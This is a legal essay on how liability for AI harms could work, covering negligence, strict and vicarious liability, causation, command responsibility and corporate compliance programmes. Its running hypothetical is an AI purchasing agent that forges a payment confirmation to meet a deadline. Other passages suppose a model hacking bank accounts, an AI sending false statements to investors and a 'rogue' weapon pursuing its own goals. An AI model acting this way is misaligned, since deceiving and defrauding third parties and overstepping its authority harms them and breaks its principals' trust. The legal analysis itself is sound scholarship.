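# Liability for an AI's harmful output and liability for failing to prevent it

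## What does it mean to be liable for an AI's output, or for failing to prevent it?

Liability is the legal obligation to answer for a wrong or a loss. In civil law that usually means paying compensation, called damages, to the person harmed, and in criminal law it means conviction and punishment. AI systems now place orders and write to customers with little human supervision, and some of what they do causes losses that nobody intended. The law can hold a company liable for such a loss in two broad ways. Liability for the output makes the company answer for what the AI did or the harm that followed, however careful the company was. Liability for failure to prevent makes it answer for its own lapse in training, monitoring or correcting the system. The company may be the developer, which builds and trains a model, or the deployer, which puts it to use, and often one company is both.

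Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that buys parts for manufacturers. A customer gives the agent a budget and a deadline. The agent works out that suppliers ship sooner once they have a payment confirmation, so it forges one. A supplier sends $1 million of parts and is never paid. By the time anyone discovers the forgery, the customer is bankrupt, so the supplier seeks compensation from the developer, with which it has no contract.

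The developer in this example could be careful, careless or lucky. The careful developer tests the agent for deception before release, checks its messages afterwards and fixes the faults it finds, but the forgery still gets through. The careless developer runs no such tests and reads none of the logs. The lucky developer is just as careless, but its agent happens never to forge anything, so nobody loses money.

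### Why AI forces the choice

If a human clerk had forged the confirmation, the supplier could sue the clerk and a prosecutor could charge the clerk with fraud. Whether the employer was also liable would be a separate question. By contrast, the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Any claim must be against a person or company involved in building or using the system. When none of them is liable, the Commission calls this a "liability gap". It does not treat every gap as a defect, since people already suffer plenty of harm for which no one is liable.

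The size of the gaps is disputed. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) sets out how existing law applies to AI harm that nobody caused deliberately. It was written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body with Ministry of Justice backing, and according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it concludes that English law can generally cope without a new regime. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) takes a similar view of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, arguing that AI agents are enough like ordinary products that targeted changes would do. But existing law can leave a loss with whoever suffered it. Where nobody was at fault and no special rule applies, the Taskforce's position is that "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the careful developer's supplier would have to absorb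 the $1 million.

### Three questions, three cases

Three questions separate the two forms of liability: what event triggers it, whether anyone must show fault, and who has to prove what.

The forgery or the loss it caused triggers liability for the output, regardless of fault. The supplier has to prove that the agent forged the confirmation and that the money went missing as a result, and most of that evidence is in the supplier's own inbox.

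Under liability for failure to prevent, the developer is liable for its own lapse, although a claim for damages still requires a harm that the lapse caused. The supplier must prove what a reasonable developer would have done, that this developer did less, and that the difference caused the supplier to lose the money. The evidence for all this is in the developer's files.

A stricter kind of supervisory duty is a standing duty, whose breach a regulator can penalise even if no harm follows. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of a hotel that is fined for operating without the sprinklers a safety rule requires, whether or not there is ever a fire. A rule that every AI purchasing agent must pass a deception test before release would work the same way.

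| Case | Liability for the output | Liability for failure to prevent | Standing duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer, $1 million lost | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Careless developer, $1 million lost | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Lucky developer (careless, no loss) | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

The careless developer is liable under every rule, so that case is of little help in choosing between them. The debate is over the other two rows, which concern whether a company that took every reasonable precaution should still pay, and whether a company that took none should escape liability because no harm occurred.

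Economists such as Shavell distinguish "act-based" from "harm-based" sanctions. The "act" is the dangerous conduct of the person the law is trying to control, not what the AI did. Examples are opening a hotel without sprinklers, or firing a gun at someone and missing. An act-based sanction applies whether or not harm follows, so for AI it corresponds to the standing duty in the last column. Suits for damages under either of the other two columns are harm-based, because they require that somebody has lost something.

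### Negligence, strict liability and the mental element

Negligence is the main form of liability for failure to prevent. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Ernest Quiroz Et Ux v. Alcoa Inc* has the standard American list of what a plaintiff must prove: a duty to meet some standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between breach and injury, and actual damages. English law has much the same elements. Courts measure breach against what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done, and they look to outside yardsticks to decide it. On US law, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that courts treat a breach of a safety statute, or of the industry's own safety standards, as strong evidence of negligence. They also describe a close relative of the purchasing agent, a model whose user tells it to make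 money and which hacks into bank accounts to do so. Its developer might well be liable, they think, but for poor precautions against that kind of malfunction and not for the hacking as such. (The purchasing case is somewhat harder for the claimant, because courts are slower to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss than for injury or damage to property.)

An example from the Law Commission illustrates the limits of negligence. A household robot, which its makers tested heavily and designed to avoid hurting people, injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. Arguing that the injury was unforeseeable is a weaker defence than it looks, because even a very small risk can count as foreseeable and the exact mechanism need not be. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, the claim fails because they breached no duty.

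Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even without proof of carelessness. In the United States, one branch of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts weigh how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add new activities. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

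Vicarious liability, which American lawyers also call respondeat superior, is one party's strict liability for another's wrong, typically an employer's for an employee's. American and English views differ on whether it could apply to AI agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that the doctrine "could plausibly be extended to AI agents" acting for their designers or users. In England, the Taskforce rejected the idea. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains its reasoning: one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI is not a legal person. An employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses an AI, as Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. The English objection is a substantial one, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee even though the employer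 need not be at fault. An American court that extended the doctrine to AI would have to decide what counts as a wrong by software. Presumably it would ask whether the same conduct by a human clerk would have been a wrong.

Most crimes, and some civil wrongs, also require a mental element: intention, knowledge or recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. Freshfields reports the Taskforce's view that an AI's false statement could give rise to deceit, the civil version of fraud, only if the developer or user intended the falsehood or was reckless about it, and also intended someone to believe it. So the purchasing agent "defrauds" the supplier only in the everyday sense of the word. The Law Commission considers a similar example in criminal law, in which a company lets an AI handle all its messages to investors and the AI learns that false statements sell better. No employee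 reads the messages before they go out. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that the company knew of any particular lie, and might also struggle to prove recklessness if the risk had seemed remote.

The purchasing case would be quite different if the careless developer's engineers had watched the agent forge confirmations in trial runs and released it anyway. They would have knowingly taken the risk, which looks like recklessness. As first described, the developer never checked for forgeries, which is negligence and not enough for an offence like fraud.

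### Causation

Both forms of liability require a causal link to the harm, but the link is different in each. Lawyers first ask whether the harm would have happened but for the conduct in question (the "but for" test). They then ask whether an independent event, called an intervening cause, broke the causal chain, and whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. If the developer is liable for the output, the chain is short, running from the forged confirmation to the lost parts. If the developer is liable for failing to prevent the output, the supplier has to show that proper testing would have exposed the forgery, which means arguing about how an opaque system would have behaved in tests that nobody ran.

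Herbosch regards this difficulty as familiar. In medical malpractice it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient, and courts have found ways to decide such cases.

A developer might also argue that the agent's own decision was the intervening cause, but this argument has been poorly received. The Taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. California has gone further. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from pleading that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant can still bring evidence on causation and foreseeability, so the section falls well short of strict liability, and a developer could still defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care.

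### Why failing to act is a special case

"Failure to prevent" sounds like an omission, and common law courts are reluctant to impose liability for omissions. A passer-by who watches a stranger drown is generally not liable. Otherwise, anyone who might have helped would be a potential defendant, and it would be hard to say where the duty ended.

The law of negligence separates making matters worse from failing to confer a benefit, as Leggatt and Burrows explained in their joint judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). Police had come to a patch of black ice that had already put one car in a ditch. They set up a warning sign, cleared the debris, then took the sign away and left. About twenty minutes later, two drivers died in a head-on collision on the same ice. The court dismissed the claim by one driver's widow because, on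 the assumed facts, the police had only failed to help. The judges contrasted two older cases about fire brigades. One brigade was liable because it turned off a building's sprinklers and the fire spread. The other was not liable for failing to get enough water after some hydrants failed and its crew could not find others in time.

There are exceptions in which a person may have to protect others from a danger that someone else created. They apply if the person has assumed responsibility for protecting them, has stopped someone else from protecting them, has a special level of control over the danger, or holds a status that carries the obligation. *Supreme Court clarifies public authority liability* (Pruden, 2024) reproduces this list, which helped the court and comes from a 2016 article by Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel.

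The control exception seems to fit AI well, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch it and switch it off, much as prison officers in an older English case could restrain the young offenders in their custody. But the UK Supreme Court found no clear authority for applying the exception beyond parental or quasi-parental responsibility, so an English claimant would be unwise to rely on it alone.

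The better argument is that holding the developer liable requires no exception to the rule on omissions, because that rule protects people who did not create the danger, and a developer that trains an agent and sends it out to deal with suppliers has created one. American law has a similar express rule in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d.) (Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm) § 39*, which covers duties that arise from earlier conduct creating a risk of physical harm. On this view, the careless developer's failure to read the logs is part of how it trained and deployed the agent, much as failing to brake is part of driving.

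The argument for holding a developer liable is weaker when a criminal misuses the system, because the harm then also depends on another person's choice. The Taskforce accepted that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger" without suitable safeguards, but expected such cases to be rare, and rarer still for general-purpose systems. It compared the developer to a knife maker. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* includes the fair objection that misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage than misuse of a knife.

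### Rules that mix the forms

Real rules seldom fit in a single column of the table. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe US product liability, which has a reputation for being strict, as a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards that varies from state to state. English law has non-delegable duties, such as a hospital's duty to keep its patients safe. A&O Shearman notes that a hospital trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic tool can be liable for a fault in the tool even if the trust took every reasonable step. The trust is formally liable for failing in its own duty, but the effect is to make it liable for the tool's output.

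The two kinds of liability most often mix in questions of proof. Sometimes a court only makes the claimant's case easier to prove. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault from the event itself without examining the software. An English court may also draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records helped create the uncertainty.

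A legislature can go further and reverse the burden of proof. The developer is then liable for the harm, or for the AI's act, unless it proves that it took proper care. Britain's failure-to-prevent offences apply this rule to corporate crime. A company is guilty when someone associated with it commits the relevant crime, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures in place. International criminal law stays closer to ordinary fault, since a prosecutor who charges a commander over subordinates' crimes must prove that the commander failed to prevent or punish them. In the purchasing agent example, a reversed burden would protect a careful developer only if it could document its tests and monitoring. Without those records, it would have to pay the $1 million, as a careless developer would.

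## What does superior responsibility hold a commander liable for?

Superior responsibility, also called command responsibility, makes a military commander or civilian superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Most of the law comes from war crimes trials. Some scholars want to apply it to AI because it covers people who committed no atrocity themselves but were in charge of those who did. A prosecutor has to prove that the superior controlled the subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures. Judges and scholars still disagree about what such a superior is guilty of.

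### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's forces in the Philippines from October 1944 until the surrender in September 1945. During that time, his troops murdered prisoners and civilians on a vast scale. American prosecutors charged that he had "failed to discharge his duty as commander" to control his men. They listed 123 acts by his troops, the first of which was a plan to wipe out much of the population of Batangas Province, where they said more than 25,000 civilians were killed or brutally mistreated. They did not allege that Yamashita had ordered or committed any of these acts.

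On 7 December 1945, a US military commission convicted Yamashita and sentenced him to hang, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*. His challenge to the commission's authority reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *In re Yamashita* (1946). The majority found that the laws of war gave him an "affirmative duty" to take whatever suitable steps he could to protect prisoners and civilians. But the Court left the evidence to the commission, so it never decided what he could have done differently. The US Army executed him in February 1946.

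Justice Murphy dissented angrily, writing that American forces had done everything they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and his control over his troops, and were now condemning him for losing that control. The commission had considered these difficulties but still found that he had not done what the circumstances required. Justice Rutledge pointed out in his dissent, reproduced on the history website PHDN, that the majority never expressly required knowledge of the crimes for guilt. Later law has tried to meet both objections by requiring proof of real control and by defining what the superior must have known.

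Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions set out a written rule in 1977. Under *Article 86* (1977), in the treaty database of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), superiors can be liable if they knew of a subordinate's breach, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures within their power. According to an ICRC factsheet, Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them.

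The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out the three elements in 1998, in a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. In a passage reproduced on the legal reference site Case Matrix Network, the trial judges wrote that international law "cannot oblige a superior to perform the impossible", so a superior is liable only for failing to take measures that were materially possible.

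The current version of superior responsibility is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). By Case Matrix Network's count, at least 16 of the court's 123 member states had put all or many of Article 28's requirements for military commanders into national law, and at least 50 others had some provision for punishing superiors who fail to act.

### Control and knowledge

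Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Formal rank creates only a presumption of control, which the defence can rebut, and a person without rank can have effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, list the evidence that ICC judges have looked for, including the power to issue orders and have them obeyed, to discipline or replace people, to send forces into action and pull them back, and to control weapons and money. Influence is not enough, however strong. Control need not be exclusive, so two superiors can be liable for the same troops.

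The law on knowledge is less settled. In Čelebići, prosecutors argued that a commander should be liable if his ignorance came from a "serious dereliction" of his duty to stay informed. *Exploring justice in extreme cases* (Robinson, 2020) shows that nearly all courts had taken this position after the Second World War. The tribunal rejected it, and its appeal judges held in 2001 that a commander is liable only if he had information available that would have put him on notice. Amnesty International similarly argued in a brief to the ICC that customary law imposes no duty to seek out information.

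Article 28 has separate rules for military commanders and civilian superiors. A military commander is liable if he "should have known" of the crimes. ICC judges have read this as a duty to find out, regardless of what information the commander already had, which Buchan and Tsagourias describe as a negligence standard. Under the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Art. 28. Responsibility of commanders & other superiors*, a civilian superior must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. The crimes must also concern activities within the civilian's effective responsibility and control.

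The AI purchasing agent that forged a payment confirmation illustrates the differences. Suppose forgery were an international crime, which it is not, and the developer's head of operations were the agent's superior. In one version, the company has logs of earlier forgeries that nobody has read. In the other, it kept no logs and ran no tests.

| Knowledge standard | Unread logs show forgeries | No logs or tests |
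|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia tribunal (information available that gives notice) | Probably met | Not met |
| Article 28, military (should have known) | Probably met | Probably met |
| Article 28, civilian (conscious disregard of clear information) | Probably not met | Not met |

An AI company's executives would normally be civilians, so the most lenient standard would apply to them. A prosecutor would need something like a memo from an engineer reporting the forgeries, which the head of operations read and ignored. Under two of the three standards, the company would be legally safer if it kept no logs, which is why critics say such standards discourage superiors from looking for wrongdoing.

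None of the three is strict liability. According to a tribunal passage on Case Matrix Network, the prosecution must always prove that the superior knew of the crimes or had information that called for further inquiry. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that even under the "should have known" standard, a commander who looked for information, assessed it reasonably and still came to the wrong conclusion is not liable.

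### Reasonable measures and the Bemba case

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese militia and sent it into the Central African Republic in 2002 to help the country's president put down a rebellion. His troops murdered, raped and looted there while he remained mostly in Congo. In March 2016 the ICC's trial judges convicted him under the part of Article 28 that covers military commanders, as someone effectively acting as one. They later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

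Bemba had set up inquiries, put a few soldiers on trial for minor looting, and written to a UN representative about the allegations. The trial judges thought these efforts too limited in "mandate, execution, and/or results". They listed what else he could have done, including training his troops properly, giving clear orders, removing officers and withdrawing from the country.

In June 2018 the ICC's Appeals Chamber acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and that a court must identify what he should have done at the time rather than list measures with hindsight. It also thought the trial judges had made too little allowance for how hard it is to investigate troops in a foreign country from a distance. As Buchan and Tsagourias summarise the result, shortcomings in a commander's measures count against him only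 if they were serious, he knew of them, and he had the practical ability and the authority to correct them.

This test would favor an AI developer with an imperfect monitoring system. A prosecutor would have to identify the particular check that a reasonable developer would have made, given what was known at the time. A harmful output and a list of evaluations the developer might have run would not be enough. Outcomes would also be hard to predict, since five appeal judges split three to two on the same record.

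### The subordinates' crime or the superior's own?

Suppose a colonel neglects to supervise his unit and its soldiers murder prisoners. A court could convict him of murder, as a participant in the soldiers' crime, or of a separate offence of neglecting his duty. Both require fault on his part. The murder conviction is somewhat like liability for an AI's harmful output, because it holds him liable for his subordinates' crime. Convicting him of neglect is a clear case of liability for failing to prevent harm.

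Article 28 appears to make superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes. The Yugoslavia tribunal moved towards holding them liable for their own failure to act. In the 2005 Halilović case, its judges wrote that a commander is responsible "not as though he had committed the crime himself". His punishment should reflect his own failure, in proportion to the gravity of the crimes.

The trial judges in Hadžihasanović adopted the same reasoning in 2006. Enver Hadžihasanović was a Bosnian army general whose forces had killed and mistreated prisoners. The judges sentenced him to five years and suggested that the special nature of this liability could justify a different sentencing scale from the one for people who take part in the crimes directly. The appeals judges cut the sentence to three and a half years, partly because he had lacked effective control over a detachment of foreign fighters.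 Bemba received a much longer sentence, 18 years, under a statute that treats the superior as responsible for the crimes themselves, although the two cases also differed in the scale and type of crimes.

Germany has split the doctrine in two. Under its Code of Crimes against International Law (2002), a superior who knowingly lets a subordinate commit a crime faces the same punishment as the perpetrator. A superior who fails to supervise properly commits a separate, lesser offence, punishable by up to five years in prison if the failure was intentional and three if it was negligent. Failing to report a subordinate's crime is also a separate offence. This avoids treating a negligent officer as a murderer, but it doesn't create a standing duty of the kind a safety regulator enforces, because the supervision offence applies only if a subordinate goes on to commit a crime that the superior could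 have foreseen and prevented.

The main objection to convicting a careless superior of his subordinates' crime is that the conviction misdescribes what he did. Mirjan Damaška, whom Robinson quotes, thought it inappropriate to group an official with murderers and torturers for negligently failing to realise what his subordinates were about to do. Genocide is the hardest case because it requires a special intent to destroy a group, which nobody can have through negligence.

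Robinson disagrees, and defends both the negligence standard and conviction for the underlying crime. He treats the superior as an accessory, and someone who helps a killer does not need to share the killer's intent to be an accessory. Criminal negligence also means a gross disregard for other people's safety, which is much worse than a slip by a busy officer. Not knowing about a risk can even be worse than knowing, because a commander who never bothers to monitor his troops may show more contempt for civilians than one who monitors them, learns of a risk and hopes no harm will result.

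Robinson's argument depends on how dangerous armed forces are. They have committed atrocities so often that the law can demand constant vigilance from their commanders, and a commander who ignores that duty can hardly plead ignorance. The same reasoning could apply to a company whose model can break into banks or hospitals. It is much less convincing for a company that sells an AI purchasing agent, where a separate supervision offence like Germany's seems a better fit.

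The choice also affects whether causation is required. If superiors are accessories to the crime, they should have contributed to it, and Robinson would require at least that their neglect raised the risk. But a commander who only fails to punish a crime afterwards cannot have caused it. The Yugoslavia tribunal therefore dropped the causation requirement, which makes sense if the offence is the commander's own dereliction. Article 28, as reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, restored it by requiring that the crimes occur "as a result of" a failure to exercise proper control.

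The judges in Bemba disagreed about what those words mean. The trial chamber thought it sufficient, but not necessary, that the crimes would not have happened without the commander's failure. Other judges required a high probability that proper action would have prevented the crimes, and two thought no causal link was needed. These differences could decide a case against an AI developer, because it is often impossible to prove what another round of testing would have changed.

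In Hadžihasanović (2003), the tribunal's appeal judges ruled that a new commander is not liable for failing to punish crimes his troops committed before he took over. Buchan and Tsagourias think this is wrong, because on the dereliction view the new commander has a duty to deal with known past crimes. They would require an officer who inherits an autonomous weapon with a bad record to reassess, reprogram or retire it. A company that buys another firm's model would be in much the same position.

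### Can an AI be a subordinate?

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that courts treat military AI systems as "digital subordinates". Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli army has used to recommend targets in Gaza. According to press reports they cite, Lavender at first marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as possible militants and was wrong in about one in ten cases. Analysts often spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, mainly checking that the target was male. Scharf and Bazzy want commanders to be liable when they knew, or should have known, that such a system would lead to unlawful attacks.

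They prefer this to strict liability, which other scholars have proposed for AI war crimes. The Rome Statute generally requires a guilty state of mind, so strict liability would need a new treaty and an amendment to the statute, and governments are unwilling to agree to either. Judges could extend superior responsibility by interpretation instead. Supporters of strict liability rely on precedents from the Yugoslavia tribunal, but these offer only limited support because they still required the crimes to be foreseeable.

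Superior responsibility is difficult to apply to AI systems because it requires subordinates who commit crimes. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, regards AI systems as tools. He argues that controlling a weapon is different in kind from controlling people, and that only a legal person who can form a criminal intention can commit a crime. He cites Alessandra Spadaro's article *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*.

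Buchan and Tsagourias give the most developed answer, although they wrote about autonomous cyber weapons, which are programs that choose and attack targets in computer networks by themselves. They first suggest that such a weapon might have the necessary mental element, because it can register its circumstances and the consequences of its actions. They prefer a simpler argument, that a "crime" under this doctrine only needs to be the prohibited act, such as an attack on a civilian network, and nobody has to be guilty of it. If a soldier who kills civilians has a defence because of mental impairment, the commander who failed to stop the killing can still be liable.

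The soldier is a good example, but it doesn't settle the question, because many war crimes require intent. If a strike hits a school because software misclassified it as a command post, that is a terrible accident unless somebody intended to hit civilians, and it is hard to say that a commander failed to prevent a crime when no crime took place. So Coco's reading is closer to current law. Scharf and Bazzy may not need digital subordinates for their main example, since human analysts approved Lavender's targets. If those analysts committed crimes, the ordinary doctrine already covers their commanders, and Coco accepts that a superior can be liable for human subordinates who misuse AI.

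Control raises a second problem. Buchan and Tsagourias think that a commander can have effective control over a weapon's software that he can monitor, redirect and switch off. In their view, a weapon that does something unexpected is still carrying out its order after processing the information differently, so they do not treat it as a disobedient soldier. But if a "rogue" weapon pursues a goal of its own outside the framework of command, they think the commander has lost control and command responsibility cannot arise. This is a serious gap for alignment, because an AI that pursues goals its developers never gave it is the main danger alignment work is meant to prevent.

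Scholars also disagree about who the superior would be. Scharf and Bazzy would count developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, since their choices about training data and thresholds shape what the system recommends. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers and developers, except for a programmer who shares control of the operation itself. Theirs is the better reading of the existing test, which requires the power to prevent or punish the crimes, so influence over them is not enough. However, a company that runs a model on its own servers does have that power after release, while one that publishes the model for download gives up most of it.

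The last requirement is notice of the risk. Chris Jenks, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict). A human pilot and an AI-enabled aircraft each bomb a school by mistake. Their commander knows this and sends both out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings. Jenks would readily hold the commander liable once further violations were reasonably foreseeable. For the first strike, nobody is criminally liable for the AI's error if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and Jenks notes that the law already accepts the same result for human mistakes.

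Jenks and Roff argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that with AI the "should have known" standard "becomes impossible for a commander to meet". They would move liability to the officials who review and approve the weapon, if its later violations were foreseeable. In a company, the counterparts of these officials would be the people who approve a model's release. Buchan and Tsagourias are less pessimistic. They think a failed exercise, a technical report or even press coverage of a defect can put a commander on notice. They would not accept a lack of technical expertise as an excuse, and they think a reasonable commander would install an available update that made the weapon better at distinguishing civilian networks from military ones.

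### Preventing, repressing and reporting

The commander's duties are a useful model for what a law on AI supervision might require, even if no court ever treats software as a subordinate. Article 28 lists three duties: to prevent crimes, to repress them, and to submit them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

The duty to prevent is the easiest to apply to AI. For soldiers, it means training them in the laws of war, giving clear orders and getting reports on whether they follow them. For an autonomous weapon, Buchan and Tsagourias would have the commander make sure that someone has tested it, that it can recognise protected targets, that it has limits on where and for how long it operates, and that a human can supervise it in real time. They don't expect anyone to check every line of code. Scharf and Bazzy add that errors and biases should be fixed through updates. If anything,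 a developer's duty should be heavier than an officer's, because a developer's training largely determines how the model will behave, while an officer's recruits arrive with their characters already formed.

Repressing a crime means stopping it while it is under way and dealing with it afterwards. For software, that would mean monitoring it, shutting it down if necessary, and fixing the fault or taking the system out of use. Speed is the main obstacle, because a program may select and attack a target before anyone can read its report. Operators also cannot reach some programs after release. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, could not communicate with its operators because the plant's network had no connection to the internet. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that in such a case a commander might even have to warn the enemy that the weapon is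 on its network. More often, a commander will need to take reasonable measures before release. Buchan and Tsagourias doubt that a reasonable commander would deploy a weapon he could neither control nor predict.

The third duty fits AI worst because no court can try a model, and retraining repairs a model without punishing it. A commander can hand a soldier over to a prosecutor, and the soldier's punishment may deter the rest of the army. Scharf and Bazzy accept this difference and would discipline the people responsible for the system, with investigators using its records to trace what went wrong. The law could still require a developer to preserve those records and report serious incidents to a regulator, but that would be a new duty with a different purpose.

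Coco suggests how superior responsibility might apply without a subordinate. If it were a stand-alone offence of failing to act, it could become a general duty to take feasible measures against certain crimes, including in cases that involve AI, though he warns that this could require significant legal development. The German supervision offence would not cover AI as it stands, because it too depends on a crime by a subordinate. To create an equivalent for AI, a legislature would have to replace that crime with something software can do, such as causing a death or doing something that would be criminal if a person did it, or penalise poor supervision even if no harm followed.

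## When does a good compliance programme excuse a company?

Companies have duties similar to a commander's, and they try to meet them through compliance programmes, which are internal systems of rules, training, monitoring and correction meant to prevent wrongdoing. Even a good programme sometimes fails, because an employee determined to break the law can usually hide it. How much the programme then helps depends heavily on which law applies. In American federal criminal law it is no defence, though it may reduce the fine or persuade prosecutors not to bring charges. In Britain, good procedures are a complete defence to several corporate crimes. Under American food and drug law, a senior officer who knew nothing of the violation can be convicted unless he was powerless to prevent it. Delaware company law, which governs most large American corporations, requires little more of directors than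 good faith.

All four bodies of law developed around human employees, so suppose a clerk at a purchasing firm, rather than an AI agent, forged the payment confirmation that cost the supplier $1 million.

### American criminal law: guilty, with a discount

Under respondeat superior, a US company is guilty of a federal crime if an employee or other agent commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Luskin (2020), in *Caring About Corporate "Due Care"*, traces the rule to a 1909 case, New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States. Congress had made railroads criminally liable for their employees' acts, and the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for what its assistant traffic manager had done. Lower courts later extended the rule to crimes for which Congress had written no such provision. They also made the benefit requirement easy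 to meet, since a potential benefit is enough even if the crime ended up hurting the company.

Under this rule, a company can be guilty even when its employee disobeyed instructions, as in United States v. Hilton Hotels (1972). Businesses in Portland, Oregon, had set up an association to attract conventions, and its hotel members agreed to buy less from suppliers that did not contribute. Two managers at the Portland Hilton told its purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. He threatened a supplier anyway, and admitted he did it out of personal pique. The appeals court upheld Hilton's antitrust conviction, reasoning that such liability would stimulate "a maximum effort by owners and managers" to keep their agents within the law. The purchasing firm would likewise be guilty of its clerk's fraud, however well it had trained him.

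Luskin thinks this reasoning undermines itself. If the purpose is to make companies take care, a company that can prove it took all reasonable care has already done what the law is meant to make it do. Punishing it anyway only moves the cost to whoever can best afford it, which makes sense in tort but not in criminal law, where guilt is supposed to depend on fault. He points out that the Supreme Court has accepted this logic in workplace discrimination cases, where an employer's efforts to prevent harassment can count in its favour. Luskin argues from principle and concedes that the data on how the strict rule affects companies' compliance efforts are inconclusive.

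American law makes up for some of this harshness at sentencing. Since 1991 the federal sentencing guidelines have had a chapter on organisations. The judge sets a base fine, often the loss or the gain from the crime, and multiplies it by a range that depends on a culpability score. The score starts at five, and an effective compliance programme takes off three points. To qualify, a company must at least:

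- adopt standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime;
- have a board that understands and oversees the programme, a senior person in charge of it, and someone running it day to day with adequate resources and access to the board;
- keep people it knows, or should know, to have a record of misconduct out of positions of substantial authority;
- train its directors, employees and, where appropriate, agents;
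- monitor and audit for crime, and let staff report it confidentially without fear of retaliation;
- reward compliance and discipline violations;
- respond to any crime it finds and change the programme to prevent a repeat.

The company must also reassess its risks from time to time. The clerk's forgery would not by itself show that the programme was ineffective.

If the purchasing firm's base fine were $1 million, a score of five would mean a fine of $1 million to $2 million. With credit for its compliance programme, the range would fall to $400,000 to $800,000. If the firm also reported the crime promptly, cooperated and accepted responsibility, the range would be $50,000 to $200,000. But according to the US Sentencing Commission's 2022 review of the guidelines, only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 received the programme credit. One likely reason is that companies with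 good programmes tend to settle before sentencing or avoid charges altogether. Another is that a company usually loses the credit if its senior people took part in the crime or if it delayed reporting.

A programme therefore matters more when prosecutors decide whether to charge. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), they consider how effective the programme was at the time of the offence and of the charging decision, so improvements made after the crime also count. They ask whether the company designed the programme well, whether it applies it in good faith and gives it enough money and authority, and whether the programme works in practice.

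The department added questions about AI to its guidance in September 2024. Prosecutors now consider whether a company has assessed the risks of the technology it uses and taken steps to reduce them. Nicole Argentieri, who then headed the Criminal Division, gave the example of "false approvals and documentation generated by AI", according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*. A forged payment confirmation would be one such document. Prosecutors also ask what controls keep a company's AI reliable and lawful, and what standard of human decision-making it measures the AI against. The National Law Review's *DOJ Updates Guidance on Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* takes this to mean that companies should keep monitoring AI after they deploy it. *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, March 2026) still treats the 2024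 text as the department's position. But these questions only arise once prosecutors are investigating a possible crime, and failing to assess AI is not itself an offence.

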